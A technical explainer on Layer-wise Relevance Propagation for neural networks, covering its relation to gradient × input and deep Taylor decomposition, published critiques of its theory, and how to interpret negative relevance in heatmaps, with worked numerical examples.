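For the other rules, the program changes the weights or the denominators before the first step. LRP-α1β0, for example, sets all negative weights to zero. Step 3 is the same operation that software libraries use to compute gradients, so existing code for training networks also runs LRP efficiently. LRP's definition doesn't require gradients, though, and Bach and colleagues stress that LRP also works for neurons whose activation function has no derivative.

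The amount of computation grows in proportion to that of a forward pass. Montavon and colleagues put the total, including the forward pass itself, at three forward passes for LRP-α1β0, five for LRP-αβ in general and seven for the pixel-range rule. These totals follow from the four steps, because each version of the weights needs one forward and one backward step, and the rules use one, two and three versions respectively. Only the first layer uses the pixel-range rule, so the factor of seven applies to a small part of the network. Samek and colleagues report that GPU implementations compute hundreds of explanations per second.

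## How the method relates to Taylor decomposition

LRP and Taylor decomposition overlap, so comparing them means comparing redistribution rules. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 produces the same heatmap as gradient × input. If the network has no biases, simple Taylor decomposition with a root point near zero also produces this heatmap. LRP-α1β0 also comes from Taylor expansions, with a separate expansion at each neuron.

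### LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The proof starts by writing the relevance of a neuron as its activation times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. LRP-0 divides by zⱼ, the sum of the contributions and the bias. For an active ReLU neuron, zⱼ is the activation aⱼ itself, so it cancels:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · aⱼcⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

The sum runs over active neurons only, because an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. Rᵢ is again an activation times a factor, and the new factor is

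cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ (over active j)

Derivatives obey the same equation. If aᵢ rises slightly, each active neuron j rises by wᵢⱼ times as much and each inactive one stays at zero, so the chain rule gives

∂f/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ (over active j)

Both calculations start from 1 at the output, where the relevance equals the score. They therefore agree in every layer, and at the input Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In the two-input network with f = 2h₁ − h₂, the factors are the values of c from the four-step calculation, 5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂. Direct differentiation gives the same factors, because f = 2(2x₁ − x₂) − (−x₁ + 3x₂) = 5x₁ − 5x₂ when both hidden neurons are active. Multiplying the factors by the input (2, 1) gives (10, −5).

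The equality holds only if the denominators include the biases, the stabiliser ε is negligible, and max pooling sends all relevance to the largest activation, as the gradient does. With a larger ε, LRP-ε is gradient × input with the slopes reduced at neurons whose sums are small.

*Not Just a Black Box* gave the first proof in 2016 by following relevance through two successive layers and showing that the activation between them cancels. Later that year, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved it for any number of layers by induction in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. Sarpong and Commey still list the result among the known reductions between methods, stating it for LRP-ε on ReLU networks without biases.

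In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) extended the result to other activation functions. LRP-ε with a negligible ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which σ(z)/z replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function σ. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are identical. For tanh, which levels off at 1, they differ: at z = 2 the slope is about 0.07 but the ratio is 0.48, so LRP passes much more relevance through a saturated neuron than gradient × input does. The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio becomes very large near zero, reaching about 50 at z = 0.01. In their experiments, LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful heatmaps for sigmoid networks, and they suspect these large ratios are the reason.

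For ReLU networks, any advantage of LRP over gradient × input must therefore come from a stabiliser or one of the other rules. The 38% of negative relevance that Montavon and colleagues found with gradient × input on MNIST would also appear in LRP-0 heatmaps of the same network. The equality also limits some criticisms of LRP to LRP-0. *Not Just a Black Box* describes a network trained to recognise DNA sequences containing two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Gradient × input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT, the paper's own method, found both. This is evidence against LRP-0, but the paper treats LRP-αβ as just another remedy for small denominators and presents the result as a weakness of LRP in general.

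A drawback of the other rules is that their results depend on how the network is wired, while gradient × input depends only on the function that the network computes near x. For example, a network can compute f = x₁ as h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂. For the input (2, 1), the score is 2, and LRP-0 assigns 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. LRP-α1β0 assigns the whole score to h₁ and then divides it between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 2 to 1, so x₂ gets 0.67 although it has no effect on the score.

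### One Taylor expansion per neuron

Montavon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that researchers had chosen among LRP rules mainly by heuristics, without a strong theoretical justification. They proposed deep Taylor decomposition to supply one. A root point for a whole network is hard to find, but a single neuron is a simple function with roots one can write down. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron's relevance in terms of the activations one layer below, and repeats this down to the pixels.

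The derivation of LRP-α1β0, which Samek and colleagues condensed to a page in 2016, starts from the same product as before, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. It assumes that cⱼ is positive and constant. One can then move cⱼ inside the ReLU:

Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼcⱼ + bⱼcⱼ)

This "relevance neuron" is an ordinary ReLU neuron with rescaled weights and bias, and its output is the relevance. It needs a root, a set of activations at which its output just reaches zero. The search starts at the actual activations and shrinks every input with a positive weight by the same fraction t, leaving the other inputs alone. At t = 1 only inhibitory inputs and the bias remain. If the bias is zero or negative, the sum can't be positive there, so it must have reached zero on the way. Solving for that point gives

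t = aⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺

where w⁺ is the positive part of a weight. Between the actual activations and the root, the neuron is linear, so a first-order expansion is exact. An input with a positive weight has changed by t · aᵢ, and its first-order term is

wᵢⱼcⱼ · t · aᵢ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Inputs with negative weights have not changed, so their terms are zero. This is LRP-α1β0.

For example, the neuron h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 3 for the input (2, 1). LRP-α1β0 assigns the neuron a relevance of 5, so c is 5/3. The positive contribution is 4, so t is 3/4. The search reduces x₁ from 2 to 0.5 and leaves x₂ at 1, which brings the neuron's activation to 2 · 0.5 − 1 = 0. The Taylor term for x₁ is 2 · (5/3) · 1.5 = 5, and the term for x₂ is zero.

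A different search would have found a different root. The supplement to the 2015 paper derives several rules by varying the search, and LRP-γ fits the same scheme. The table shows four searches applied to h₁, again with a relevance of 5.

| Search | Root (x₁, x₂) | Message to x₁ | Message to x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all inputs equally | (0, 0) | 6.67 | −1.67 | LRP-0 |
| Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 5 | 0 | LRP-α1β0 |
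| Shrink inputs with positive weights twice as fast as the others | (0.29, 0.57) | 5.71 | −0.71 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 |
| Take the shortest route to a root | (0.8, 1.6) | 4 | 1 | w²-rule |

For neurons with a bias, the first search gives LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator. The w²-rule assigns positive relevance to x₂, an inhibitory input, because its search raises x₂ to switch the neuron off.

The assumption about c must hold again one layer down, or the procedure would stop after one step. Under LRP-α1β0, the relevance of neuron i is aᵢcᵢ with

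cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ⁺ · aⱼcⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺

No term in this expression is negative, but the expression isn't constant, because aᵢ also affects aⱼ and the sum in the denominator. Montavon and colleagues argue that this effect is weak because two nested sums dilute it. In a network with only two inputs, there is little dilution, and raising x₁ from 2 to 3 raises its factor from 2.5 to 3.33. Treating the expression as constant is more plausible with hundreds of inputs per neuron, though the argument doesn't bound the error.

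In their 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues indirectly checked the assumption of a constant factor by training a separate small model to predict relevance from the activations below. They could decompose this model's predictions without the assumption. On a digit-detection network with two nonlinear layers, the small model's heatmaps were similar in quality to those from the approximation. They also found deep Taylor heatmaps more complete than those from sensitivity analysis and nearest-root Taylor decomposition. These comparisons were mostly visual.

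The derivation also forbids positive biases, which large image classifiers have. The 2015 paper treated such biases in CaffeNet and GoogleNet as extra neurons that can receive relevance. By 2017, Montavon and colleagues recommended training networks with biases of zero or below.

### The derivation does not cover LRP-α2β1

LRP-α1β0 is designed to produce no negative relevance when the score is positive. The 2015 paper calls a heatmap "consistent" if it conserves relevance and has no negative values, which amounts to assuming that no pixel is evidence against the class. Ancona and colleagues object that this assumption is false for the networks they tested, where removing some pixels increased the score.

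LRP-α2β1 violates the requirement and has no such derivation, so Montavon and colleagues' advice to switch to it for negative relevance is based on practical experience. One can still find a root for it by working backwards from how it divides the relevance. It divides the relevance of 5 at h₁ into 10 and −5, which are the first-order terms for the root (−1, −2). But this root would be an impossible input in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because activations there are never negative.

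The rule with the strongest theoretical basis didn't always give the best heatmaps. In the supplement to the 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues report that deep Taylor heatmaps varied less in quality between networks, while LRP needed different parameters for each. LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet and much negative relevance on MNIST. With suitable parameters, however, LRP heatmaps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The theory did not explain this, and the authors left it to future work.

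### Objections to deep Taylor decomposition

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, argue that deep Taylor decomposition assumes that every neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is true only in the last layer. The derivation requires only that relevance equal activation times a constant factor c, though that factor may not be constant.

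Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examine the theory in more detail. They were responding to claims that its theoretical basis makes LRP trustworthy. Their main result concerns how the root point changes when the activations change. Suppose a hidden neuron has activation a and relevance g · (a − r), where g is a slope and r is the neuron's value at the root. To pass relevance to the next layer down, the method needs the derivative of this expression with respect to a:

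g · (1 − dr/da)

If r is constant, the derivative is g, the ordinary gradient. This holds in every layer, so the final heatmap is the gradient times the difference between the input and its root. If the root is zero, the heatmap is gradient × input. The roots only need to be constant within a linear region, a set of neighbouring inputs for which the network has the same gradient.

If r varies with a, the derivative can take any value. Let g = 2 and a = 3. With r fixed at 0, the relevance is 6 and the derivative is 2. With r = a − 3, the root is still 0 at a = 3 and the relevance is still 6, but the derivative is 0 and nothing reaches the layer below. With r = 6 − 2a, the root and relevance are also unchanged, but the derivative is 6, three times the gradient. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify virtually any explanation by choosing how the roots vary with the input. Requiring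 the relevance to be zero at the root for every possible input would rule out some of these choices. It would fix the total that reaches the layer below, but not how it is divided.

Even for a single neuron, the root can be chosen in many ways. For h₁, the point (2, 4) is also a root with non-negative values. It keeps x₁ unchanged and raises x₂ until the neuron switches off, so x₂ would get the entire relevance of 5 even though it lowered the neuron's activation. This choice goes against the preference for nearby roots, but that preference is a convention. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this freedom with Shapley values, the only method of dividing credit in game theory that satisfies a certain set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

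The practical rules avoid the derivative of the root by treating c as constant. This can be correct locally if the root lies in the same linear region as the actual activations, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not relax this condition. They tested the condition on a network with three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights and no positive biases, using 1,000 random inputs. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. In 13.85% of cases, the root produced exactly the same network output as the input, so moving to it removed nothing from the score. The network was tiny and untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about image classifiers. But the theory is supposed to hold for any such network, so one counterexample refutes a general guarantee.

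Sixt and Landgraf's objection to the rule about biases is less damaging. The 2015 paper requires non-positive biases partly so that an input of all zeros is a root. They point out that such a root can be useless. For example, the function max(0, x − 1) is zero at x = 0, but its slope there is also zero, so an expansion at that point gives x no relevance at x = 3, where the output is 2. However, the derivation of LRP-α1β0 uses the nearest root along the search direction, here x = 1, and takes the slope from the active side. This gives 1 · (3 − 1) = 2, the full output.

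The critique removes a reason to trust LRP heatmaps before testing them, but it does not show that they are wrong. Montavon and colleagues had already conceded part of the critique in 2015, when they wrote that one cannot list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and that the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm. If so, the case for a particular rule depends on experiments.

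Kindermans and colleagues propose using the data to choose the root. They treat an input as a mixture of a signal, which indicates the class, and distractors, which do not. Suppose x₁ is the signal plus a distractor, x₂ is the distractor alone, and the neuron computes x₁ − x₂ to recover the signal. With a signal of 3 and a distractor of 2, the input is (5, 2). LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 5 to x₁ and −2 to x₂, although x₂ carries no signal. Removing only the signal gives the root (2, 2), and the relevances become 3 and 0. LRP-α1β0 uses the same root here, but this is not guaranteed in general.

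Kindermans and colleagues used regression to estimate each neuron's signal direction, and used it to search for the root. They compared the resulting rule with LRP-0 on a small MNIST network as they added more noise to the images. LRP-0 gave crisp heatmaps for clean digits, partly because the background pixels were exactly zero. As the noise increased, its heatmaps deteriorated, while the learned rule's heatmaps changed much less. The authors called the evaluation preliminary and asked for benchmarks in which the relevant part of the input is known.

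## What negative relevance means

Bach and colleagues interpreted positive relevance at a pixel as evidence that the object is present and negative relevance as evidence that it is absent. "Evidence" here means the amount a pixel adds to or subtracts from the class score. If the positive relevances in a heatmap add up to 14 and the negative ones to −3, the score is 11, and the pixels with negative relevance have lowered it by 3. This interpretation predates deep Taylor decomposition, which cannot explain negative relevance in LRP heatmaps because the rule it justifies produces none when the score is positive.

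Relevance values are relative to a score of zero. In one of their heatmaps, Bach and colleagues explain the score for "6" on an image of a handwritten 2. The lower part of the digit has high positive relevance because a 6 has ink there too. The arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, has negative relevance that outweighs the positive relevance, so the score for "6" is below zero.

### Three things that negative relevance is not

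It is easy to confuse negative relevance with a negative derivative, an inhibitory weight, or evidence for a rival class.

A negative derivative describes how the class score would respond to a change in the input, not whether the input's current value supports the class. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 multiplies each input value by its derivative, so a white pixel with the value −1 and a derivative of −3 has a relevance of (−1) · (−3) = 3. This positive relevance means that the pixel's whiteness supports the class.

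An inhibitory weight is a fixed property of the trained network, whereas relevance is computed for a particular input and output. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, where f = 2h₁ − h₂, the input x₂ excites h₂ through a weight of 3, but the message from h₂ to x₂ is −3 because h₂ lowers the score.

LRP starts from the score of one class and sets the others to zero, so evidence for a rival class does not enter the calculation. Suppose a pixel contributes −1 to the score for "3" and −4 to the score for "8". The heatmap for "3" marks it as negative, although it helps the network choose "3" over "8". A pixel that contributes 2 to "3" and 5 to "8" would look like support for "3", even though it raises the score for "8" more. In a real example from Bach and colleagues, the middle stroke of a handwritten 3 has positive relevance for both "3" and "8".

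### How minus signs arise

Under LRP-0, the sign of a message is the product of three signs:

sign(Rᵢ←ⱼ) = sign(zᵢⱼ) · sign(zⱼ) · sign(Rⱼ)

The total zⱼ of an active ReLU neuron is positive, so only a negative contribution can change the sign of the relevance passed back through it. If all the inputs are positive, a path from an input to the output carries negative relevance when it crosses an odd number of negative weights and positive relevance when it crosses an even number.

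For the input (2, 1), the path from x₁ through h₂ crosses two negative weights and has a relevance of 2. Setting x₁ to zero raises h₂ from 1 to 3, which takes 2 more points off the score. So x₁ supports the class by suppressing a neuron that opposes it, and in this example the relevance equals the size of that effect.

LRP-α1β0 discards this path because it ignores negative contributions. The heatmap therefore loses some positive evidence along with the negative, namely any support that comes from suppressing neurons that oppose the output.

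The sign of an input's relevance is the sign of the sum over all its paths. For x₁, the paths contribute 8 and 2, both positive. In a deep network, a pixel has a huge number of paths, some positive and some negative, so a relevance near zero can mean either that the pixel hardly matters or that strong effects cancel.

### Conservation does not determine the signs

The sign changes come from the rule and not from conservation. Bach and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear classifier and a rule that shares the score by the size of each contribution:

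Rᵢ = f(x) · |zᵢ| / Σₖ |zₖ|

The shares add up to f(x), but none can have the opposite sign to the output. When the score is positive, an input that lowered it can therefore appear as support, as in the earlier example with contributions of 6 and −1. When the score is negative, all inputs seem to oppose the class. For example, contributions of 2, −5 and −1 give a score of −4 and shares of −1, −2.5 and −0.5, so the first input appears as evidence against the class even though it raised the score. Bach and colleagues call this unrealistic for many classification problems.

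They prefer to give each input its own contribution plus an equal part of the bias b:

Rᵢ = zᵢ + b/V

where V is the number of inputs. This separates supporting from opposing inputs, but a large bias can still blur the distinction. If the classifier with contributions 2, −5 and −1 has a bias of 6, its score is 2 and the shares are 4, −3 and 1. The third input lowered the score and still ends up with positive relevance.

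Bach and colleagues' definition of LRP does not require the sign change, so a method can count as LRP without showing negative evidence. Some LRP rules do show evidence against a prediction, but LRP-α1β0 shows none when the score is positive.

### Digits explained as the wrong class

Handwritten digits are useful for studying negative evidence because there are only ten classes and people know which strokes tell them apart. In 2015, Samek and colleagues computed LRP heatmaps of the evidence for the class "9" in images of a 3. The blank area at the upper left has negative relevance because a 9 has a stroke there that closes the loop, while the blank area at the lower left has positive relevance because a 9 is also blank there. The heatmap changes when the 3 is slightly rotated.

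Deconvolution could not produce such a picture because it discards the negative signals that would mark evidence against "9". It also uses information from the particular image only in pooling layers, and this network had none. Its heatmaps therefore showed average features of the class and did not adapt to the individual digit.

Bach and colleagues report similar patterns for other pairs of digits. The open top of a 4 is evidence for "4" and against "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there. The gaps on the left of a 3 are evidence for "3" and against "8". The patterns were similar in networks with ReLU and with tanh neurons. A ReLU network trained for 10,000 steps instead of a million had an accuracy of about 97.0% instead of 99.2%, and its heatmaps showed broader patches of positive and negative relevance.

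These heatmaps agree with human intuition, but that is weak evidence that they describe the network. A more direct check is to change the negative pixels and measure how the score changes. Bach and colleagues computed heatmaps of threes for the class "8", then swapped black and white in the pixels, starting with the most negative. After enough swaps, the network classified the threes as eights. Doing the same to fours, with "9" as the target, raised the score for "9" only moderately, and the altered fours looked like a noisy blob on a stick, not a clear 9. In both cases the score of the true class fell sharply.

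Bach and colleagues used LRP-0 without a stabiliser in their digit experiments. For their ReLU networks, this is equivalent to gradient × input, apart from the treatment of biases. Showing a missing stroke as negative evidence therefore distinguishes LRP from deconvolution and from sensitivity analysis with squared or absolute derivatives, but not from every gradient-based method.

### How a blank area can carry relevance

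In these examples, much of the evidence is in the blank pixels. Like gradient × input, LRP-0 can assign relevance to a blank pixel only if its encoded value is not zero. In their first digit experiment, Bach and colleagues normalised the pixels to an average of zero, which left white pixels with a value close to zero. In the second, which produced the heatmaps of fours and threes, they set white to −1 and black to 1 so that the network could use both as evidence.

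Changing the pixel encoding can remove negative evidence from the heatmap without changing the classifier's scores. For example, a pixel at the upper left might have a weight of 2 for the class "9". If white is −1 and black is 1, a blank pixel contributes −2, which appears as negative relevance. If the pixels are rescaled so that white is 0 and black is 1, the classifier needs a weight of 4 and a bias that is lower by 2 to compute the same score. The blank pixel now contributes 0, and the −2 is part of the bias, which no heatmap shows. Black ink in the same place would have a relevance of 2 in the first encoding and 4 in the second.

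The pixel-range rule avoids this dependence on zero, but it doesn't introduce negative relevance. A blank pixel gets negative relevance under this rule only if some has already reached the first hidden layer, which depends on the rules used in higher layers.

### How much negative relevance a rule produces

Montavon and colleagues compared several settings on one convolutional network for MNIST digits. With LRP-αβ, they used the same α and β in every hidden layer and the pixel-range rule at the input.

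| Method | Negative share of total relevance | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Taylor decomposition, root near zero | 38% | more complete than sensitivity maps, with much negative relevance |
| LRP-α1β0 | none | fairly uniform along the contours of the digit |
| LRP-α2β1 | 5% | negative in a few regions, such as a gap in the upper loop of an 8 |
| LRP-α3β2 | 30% | negative in seemingly random places |

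Every row uses the same network and digits, so the range from none to 38% comes from the method. Part of the gap between the first row and the others may come from the input rule, since simple Taylor decomposition does not use the pixel-range rule.

For LRP-αβ, the user sets the proportion of negative messages in advance. At a neuron with contributions of both signs, negative messages make up a third of the total magnitude under LRP-α2β1 and two fifths under LRP-α3β2. The shares at the pixels are lower, at 5% and 30%, presumably because messages of opposite sign cancel when they meet at the same neuron or pixel. The 5% is therefore what remains after the rule has created a fixed proportion of negative messages and the network's connections have mixed them, and it does not estimate how much of the image opposes the class. Similarly, the zero in the second row results from the choice of LRP-α1β0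 and is not a finding about the digits.

LRP's developers have nevertheless recommended LRP-α2β1 when negative relevance is of interest. Bach and colleagues argue that a ReLU neuron is active only when its total input is positive, so its negative messages should add up to less than its positive ones. LRP-α2β1 ensures this by fixing the ratio of negative to positive messages at 1 to 2. The argument is reasonable, except for neurons with a large positive bias, but it does not justify this particular ratio. In general the ratio is β/(1 + β), which is below one for every permitted β, including the β = 2 that gave random-looking heatmaps. The argument also does not justify using the same ratio at every neuron, however weak the negative contributions are.

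Montavon and colleagues judge the heatmaps by how they look. Negative relevance in the gap in the loop of an 8 is believable as evidence against "8", but scattered negative pixels are not. This is a sensible reason to prefer LRP-α2β1 to LRP-α3β2 on this network, and guided backpropagation could not have marked the gap as negative. But no one knows the correct share of negative relevance in these images, so we can say only that 5% is more plausible than 30%. LRP-α2β1 also had mixed results on CaffeNet, GoogleNet and MNIST in the 2015 experiments, so the setting does not transfer reliably.

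They also suggest looking for negative relevance when a network is uncertain about a prediction, because some of its inputs probably contradict that prediction and a heatmap should be able to show them. That makes sense, but LRP-α2β1 applies the same ratio of positive to negative relevance to confident and uncertain predictions. LRP-0 lets the ratio follow the actual contributions, but its heatmaps are noisier.

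### Signed scores for words

Words are easier to judge than pixels, because a single word can clearly fit or not fit a topic. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied LRP to a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts into twenty topics and was right for about 80% of the test documents. The network receives each word as 300 numbers. LRP assigns relevance to each number, and the word's relevance is the sum of these values. If a word had only three numbers, with relevances of 4, −1 and −5, its relevance would be −2. For sensitivity analysis, Arras and colleagues summed the squared derivatives, so a word's score could never be negative.

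One example of the difference is a post from a newsgroup about space that contains the word "ride". In explaining the score for a topic other than motorcycles, LRP gave "ride" strongly negative relevance, whereas sensitivity analysis highlighted it slightly, as though it supported the topic.

To test the signs of the scores on many documents, Arras and colleagues computed word scores for the correct topic in posts that the network had misclassified. They then deleted words, starting with the lowest score, by setting the 300 numbers that represent each one to zero. With LRP, they deleted the words that most opposed the correct topic first, and accuracy rose. With sensitivity analysis, they first deleted the words to which the network was least sensitive, and this changed accuracy less than deleting random words did.

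This is good evidence that negative relevance identified words that worked against the correct answer. The comparison between methods is one-sided, though, because unsigned scores cannot put opposing words at the bottom of the list. Gradient × input, which also has signs, would have been a fairer comparison. Arras and colleagues used LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 and sent the relevance at the pooling layer to the largest activation. On a ReLU network, the main difference from gradient × input is that they divided each bias equally among the inputs, so gradient × input would probably have done almost as well. The test also suits both LRP and gradient × input because it deletes a word by setting it to zero, the value at which they assign no relevance.

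### Whether negative always means "against"

A network with one input is enough to show that the reading can fail:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), f = h₁ − 2h₂

The score rises until x = 1 and then falls. At x = 1.5, h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. LRP-0 sends x a message of 1.5 through h₁ and one of −3 through h₂, for a relevance of −1.5, and the remaining 2 goes to the bias of h₂. So x appears to oppose the output. This matches the slope at x = 1.5 but not the effect of removing x, since setting x to zero would lower the score from 0.5 to 0. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, x receives the whole 0.5, so the sign of its relevance depends on how the rule treats biases.

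In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) examined how best to read negative scores when the correct reasoning is known. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on logical tasks built from AND, OR and exclusive-or (exactly one input is true) gates. Each task also included irrelevant inputs, which had no influence on the answer. An explanation failed if any input needed for the answer scored lower than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. For 14 explanation methods, they compared three readings: leaving the scores unchanged, replacing negative scores with zero, and taking absolute values.

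Suppose two needed inputs have scores of 0.8 and −0.6, and the highest-scoring irrelevant input has 0.1. The explanation fails with the original scores, because −0.6 is below 0.1. It also fails when negative scores are cut off at 0, because 0 is still below 0.1. It passes with absolute values, because 0.6 is above 0.1.

No reading was best for all methods. Absolute values worked best for integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input. The cut-off worked best for the form of LRP that Schwenke and Atzmueller applied to both kinds of network, and the original scores worked best for three transformer-specific variants of LRP. The cut-off may have done well partly because it creates ties, which do not count as failures under the stated definition. For example, if a needed input scores −0.3 and an irrelevant one −0.2, the cut-off turns both into zero.

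All of these networks had learned their tasks perfectly, but no method consistently found all the needed inputs, even with the best reading for each method. Averaged over the tasks, the general form of LRP failed in about 46% of cases, and the three transformer variants failed in 35%, 36% and 53%. Integrated gradients had the lowest failure rate, at 26%.

The study tests whether an input was needed, not whether it supported or opposed the output. Its results therefore count against ranking inputs by signed relevance and treating the lowest-ranked ones as unimportant, but they do not refute the interpretation of negative relevance as evidence against the output. Exclusive-or, which most methods handled badly, also exposes a limit of any single signed score, because whether a true input supports or opposes the answer "true" depends entirely on the other inputs.

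Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) found similar evidence on images in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They propose a variant that divides by the number of a neuron's inputs instead of the sum of their contributions, which avoids small denominators. They tested it and several standard rules on digits with uneven grey backgrounds, keeping a set percentage of the most relevant pixels and blacking out the rest. With pixels ranked by signed relevance, every method lost accuracy when about 20% to 80% of the pixels were kept. Negative pixels come last in this ranking, so Nyiri and Gibaru concluded that these pixels also matter. Ranking by absolute value gave over 98% accuracy for every digit with only 5% of the pixels, although the signed ranking was better at the smallest percentages. The negative pixels also seemed to lie closest to the digit.

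Putting negative pixels back can help the network recognise the correct class even if they lower that class's score, because accuracy depends on which class scores highest. For example, a pixel that lowers the score for "3" by one point and the score for "8" by four improves the position of "3" relative to "8". Putting the pixels back may also help because blacking out those around a stroke creates shapes the network has never seen, which would be compatible with the same lowering of the score. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

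A negative pixel counts against the class as the network has learned it, which may differ from the class as people understand it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a classifier to tell smiling from non-smiling faces after adding a watermark to every photograph. The watermark was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. In the heatmap of one non-smiling person, the mouth correctly counts towards "Not Smiling", but a bold watermark in the corner counts against it. For "Smiling", a bold watermark is strong positive evidence, and in some images the classifier seems to ignore the mouth. Although a watermark is not part of a person's expression, these signs describe the classifier correctly because they match the correlation Delzer and Bender planted. These are selected images and not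 a systematic test, but the planted correlation gives a known answer to check them against, which most heatmaps lack.

Bach and colleagues had already seen something similar without planting anything. They applied LRP to an older kind of image classifier that uses statistics of small local patterns, and found that the tails of aeroplanes consistently counted against the class "aeroplane". They also trained a classifier to detect polygons. The positive training images contained at least one polygon, with or without circles, and the negative ones were empty or contained only circles. A circle therefore did not rule out a polygon, but the areas around circles had weakly negative relevance.

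## Why normalising at each neuron reduces noise

Negative contributions let LRP show evidence against a class, but they are also a source of noise. A noisy heatmap can be scattered, with very different scores on neighbouring pixels. For example, the rows 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, −1, 6, 0 both add up to 10, but the differences between neighbours add up to 1 in the first row and 19 in the second. A noisy heatmap can also be unstable, changing a great deal when the image changes invisibly, or it can compress poorly, because random detail takes more storage than large uniform areas. These measures can disagree, since a chessboard pattern that never changes is scattered but stable and compresses well.

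### Why gradients are noisy in deep ReLU networks

The gradient at a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output score. A path adds the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and nothing otherwise. When a small change to the image switches a neuron off, all the paths through it drop out of the sum. The gradient jumps, but the score hardly changes because the neuron's activation was already close to zero. Samek and colleagues argued in 2015 that this on-off switching makes sensitivity heatmaps show mostly local detail.

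Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how the effect grows with depth in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). They built networks with one input and 200 ReLU neurons per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually between neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with each value unrelated to the one before. They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is 1/2ᴸ for a neuron L layers below the output. The proof assumes that each input activates half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both. Half of the neurons active for one input are therefore also active for the other, so the fraction of shared paths halves with every layer. After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. In residual networks, where some connections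 skip layers, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with batch normalisation and rescaled layers.

These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect gradients to shatter less once a network is trained. The proof's assumption also doesn't fit two nearly identical images, since they activate mostly the same neurons. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) provide more direct evidence in *SmoothGrad*, from a trained image classifier. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a noisy copy that looked the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply.

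Differentiation also magnifies fine detail. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) attributes the noise in gradient heatmaps to this effect.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists two other explanations for the noise: the scattered pixels may be important to the network's prediction, or important features may have small derivatives because the score has saturated. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, write that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and that smoothing an explanation can make it less faithful. A clean heatmap is therefore an improvement only if the noise it leaves out did not affect the prediction.

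### Shares that add up to one

Deconvolution multiplies the backward signal by the weights of each layer without rescaling it. Suppose two neurons each have a backward signal of 1 and two inputs. If the weights are 10 at the first neuron and 0.1 at the second, the first sends a signal of 10 to each of its inputs and the second sends 0.1. Such differences multiply from layer to layer, so a few large signals can dominate the heatmap, as Samek and colleagues point out.

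LRP divides each input's contribution to a neuron by the neuron's total. If both neurons have a relevance of 1 and all the inputs are equally active, each neuron sends 0.5 to each of its inputs. Multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 100 does not change these shares if the neuron has no bias.

However, shares of opposite sign can still be very large, as with the earlier neuron whose contributions were 6 and −5.9. Their absolute values determine how much a neuron can amplify relevance. The table shows the sum of these values for that neuron and the upper limit of the sum for any active ReLU neuron without a bias.

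| Rule | Shares | Sum of absolute shares | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 60, −59 | 119 | none |
| LRP-ε (ε = 0.1) | 30, −29.5 | 59.5 | none |
| LRP-γ (γ = 1) | 1.97, −0.97 | 2.93 | 3 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 2, −1 | 3 | 3 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

For LRP-γ, the limit is (2 + γ)/γ, so it rises to 9 for γ = 0.25.

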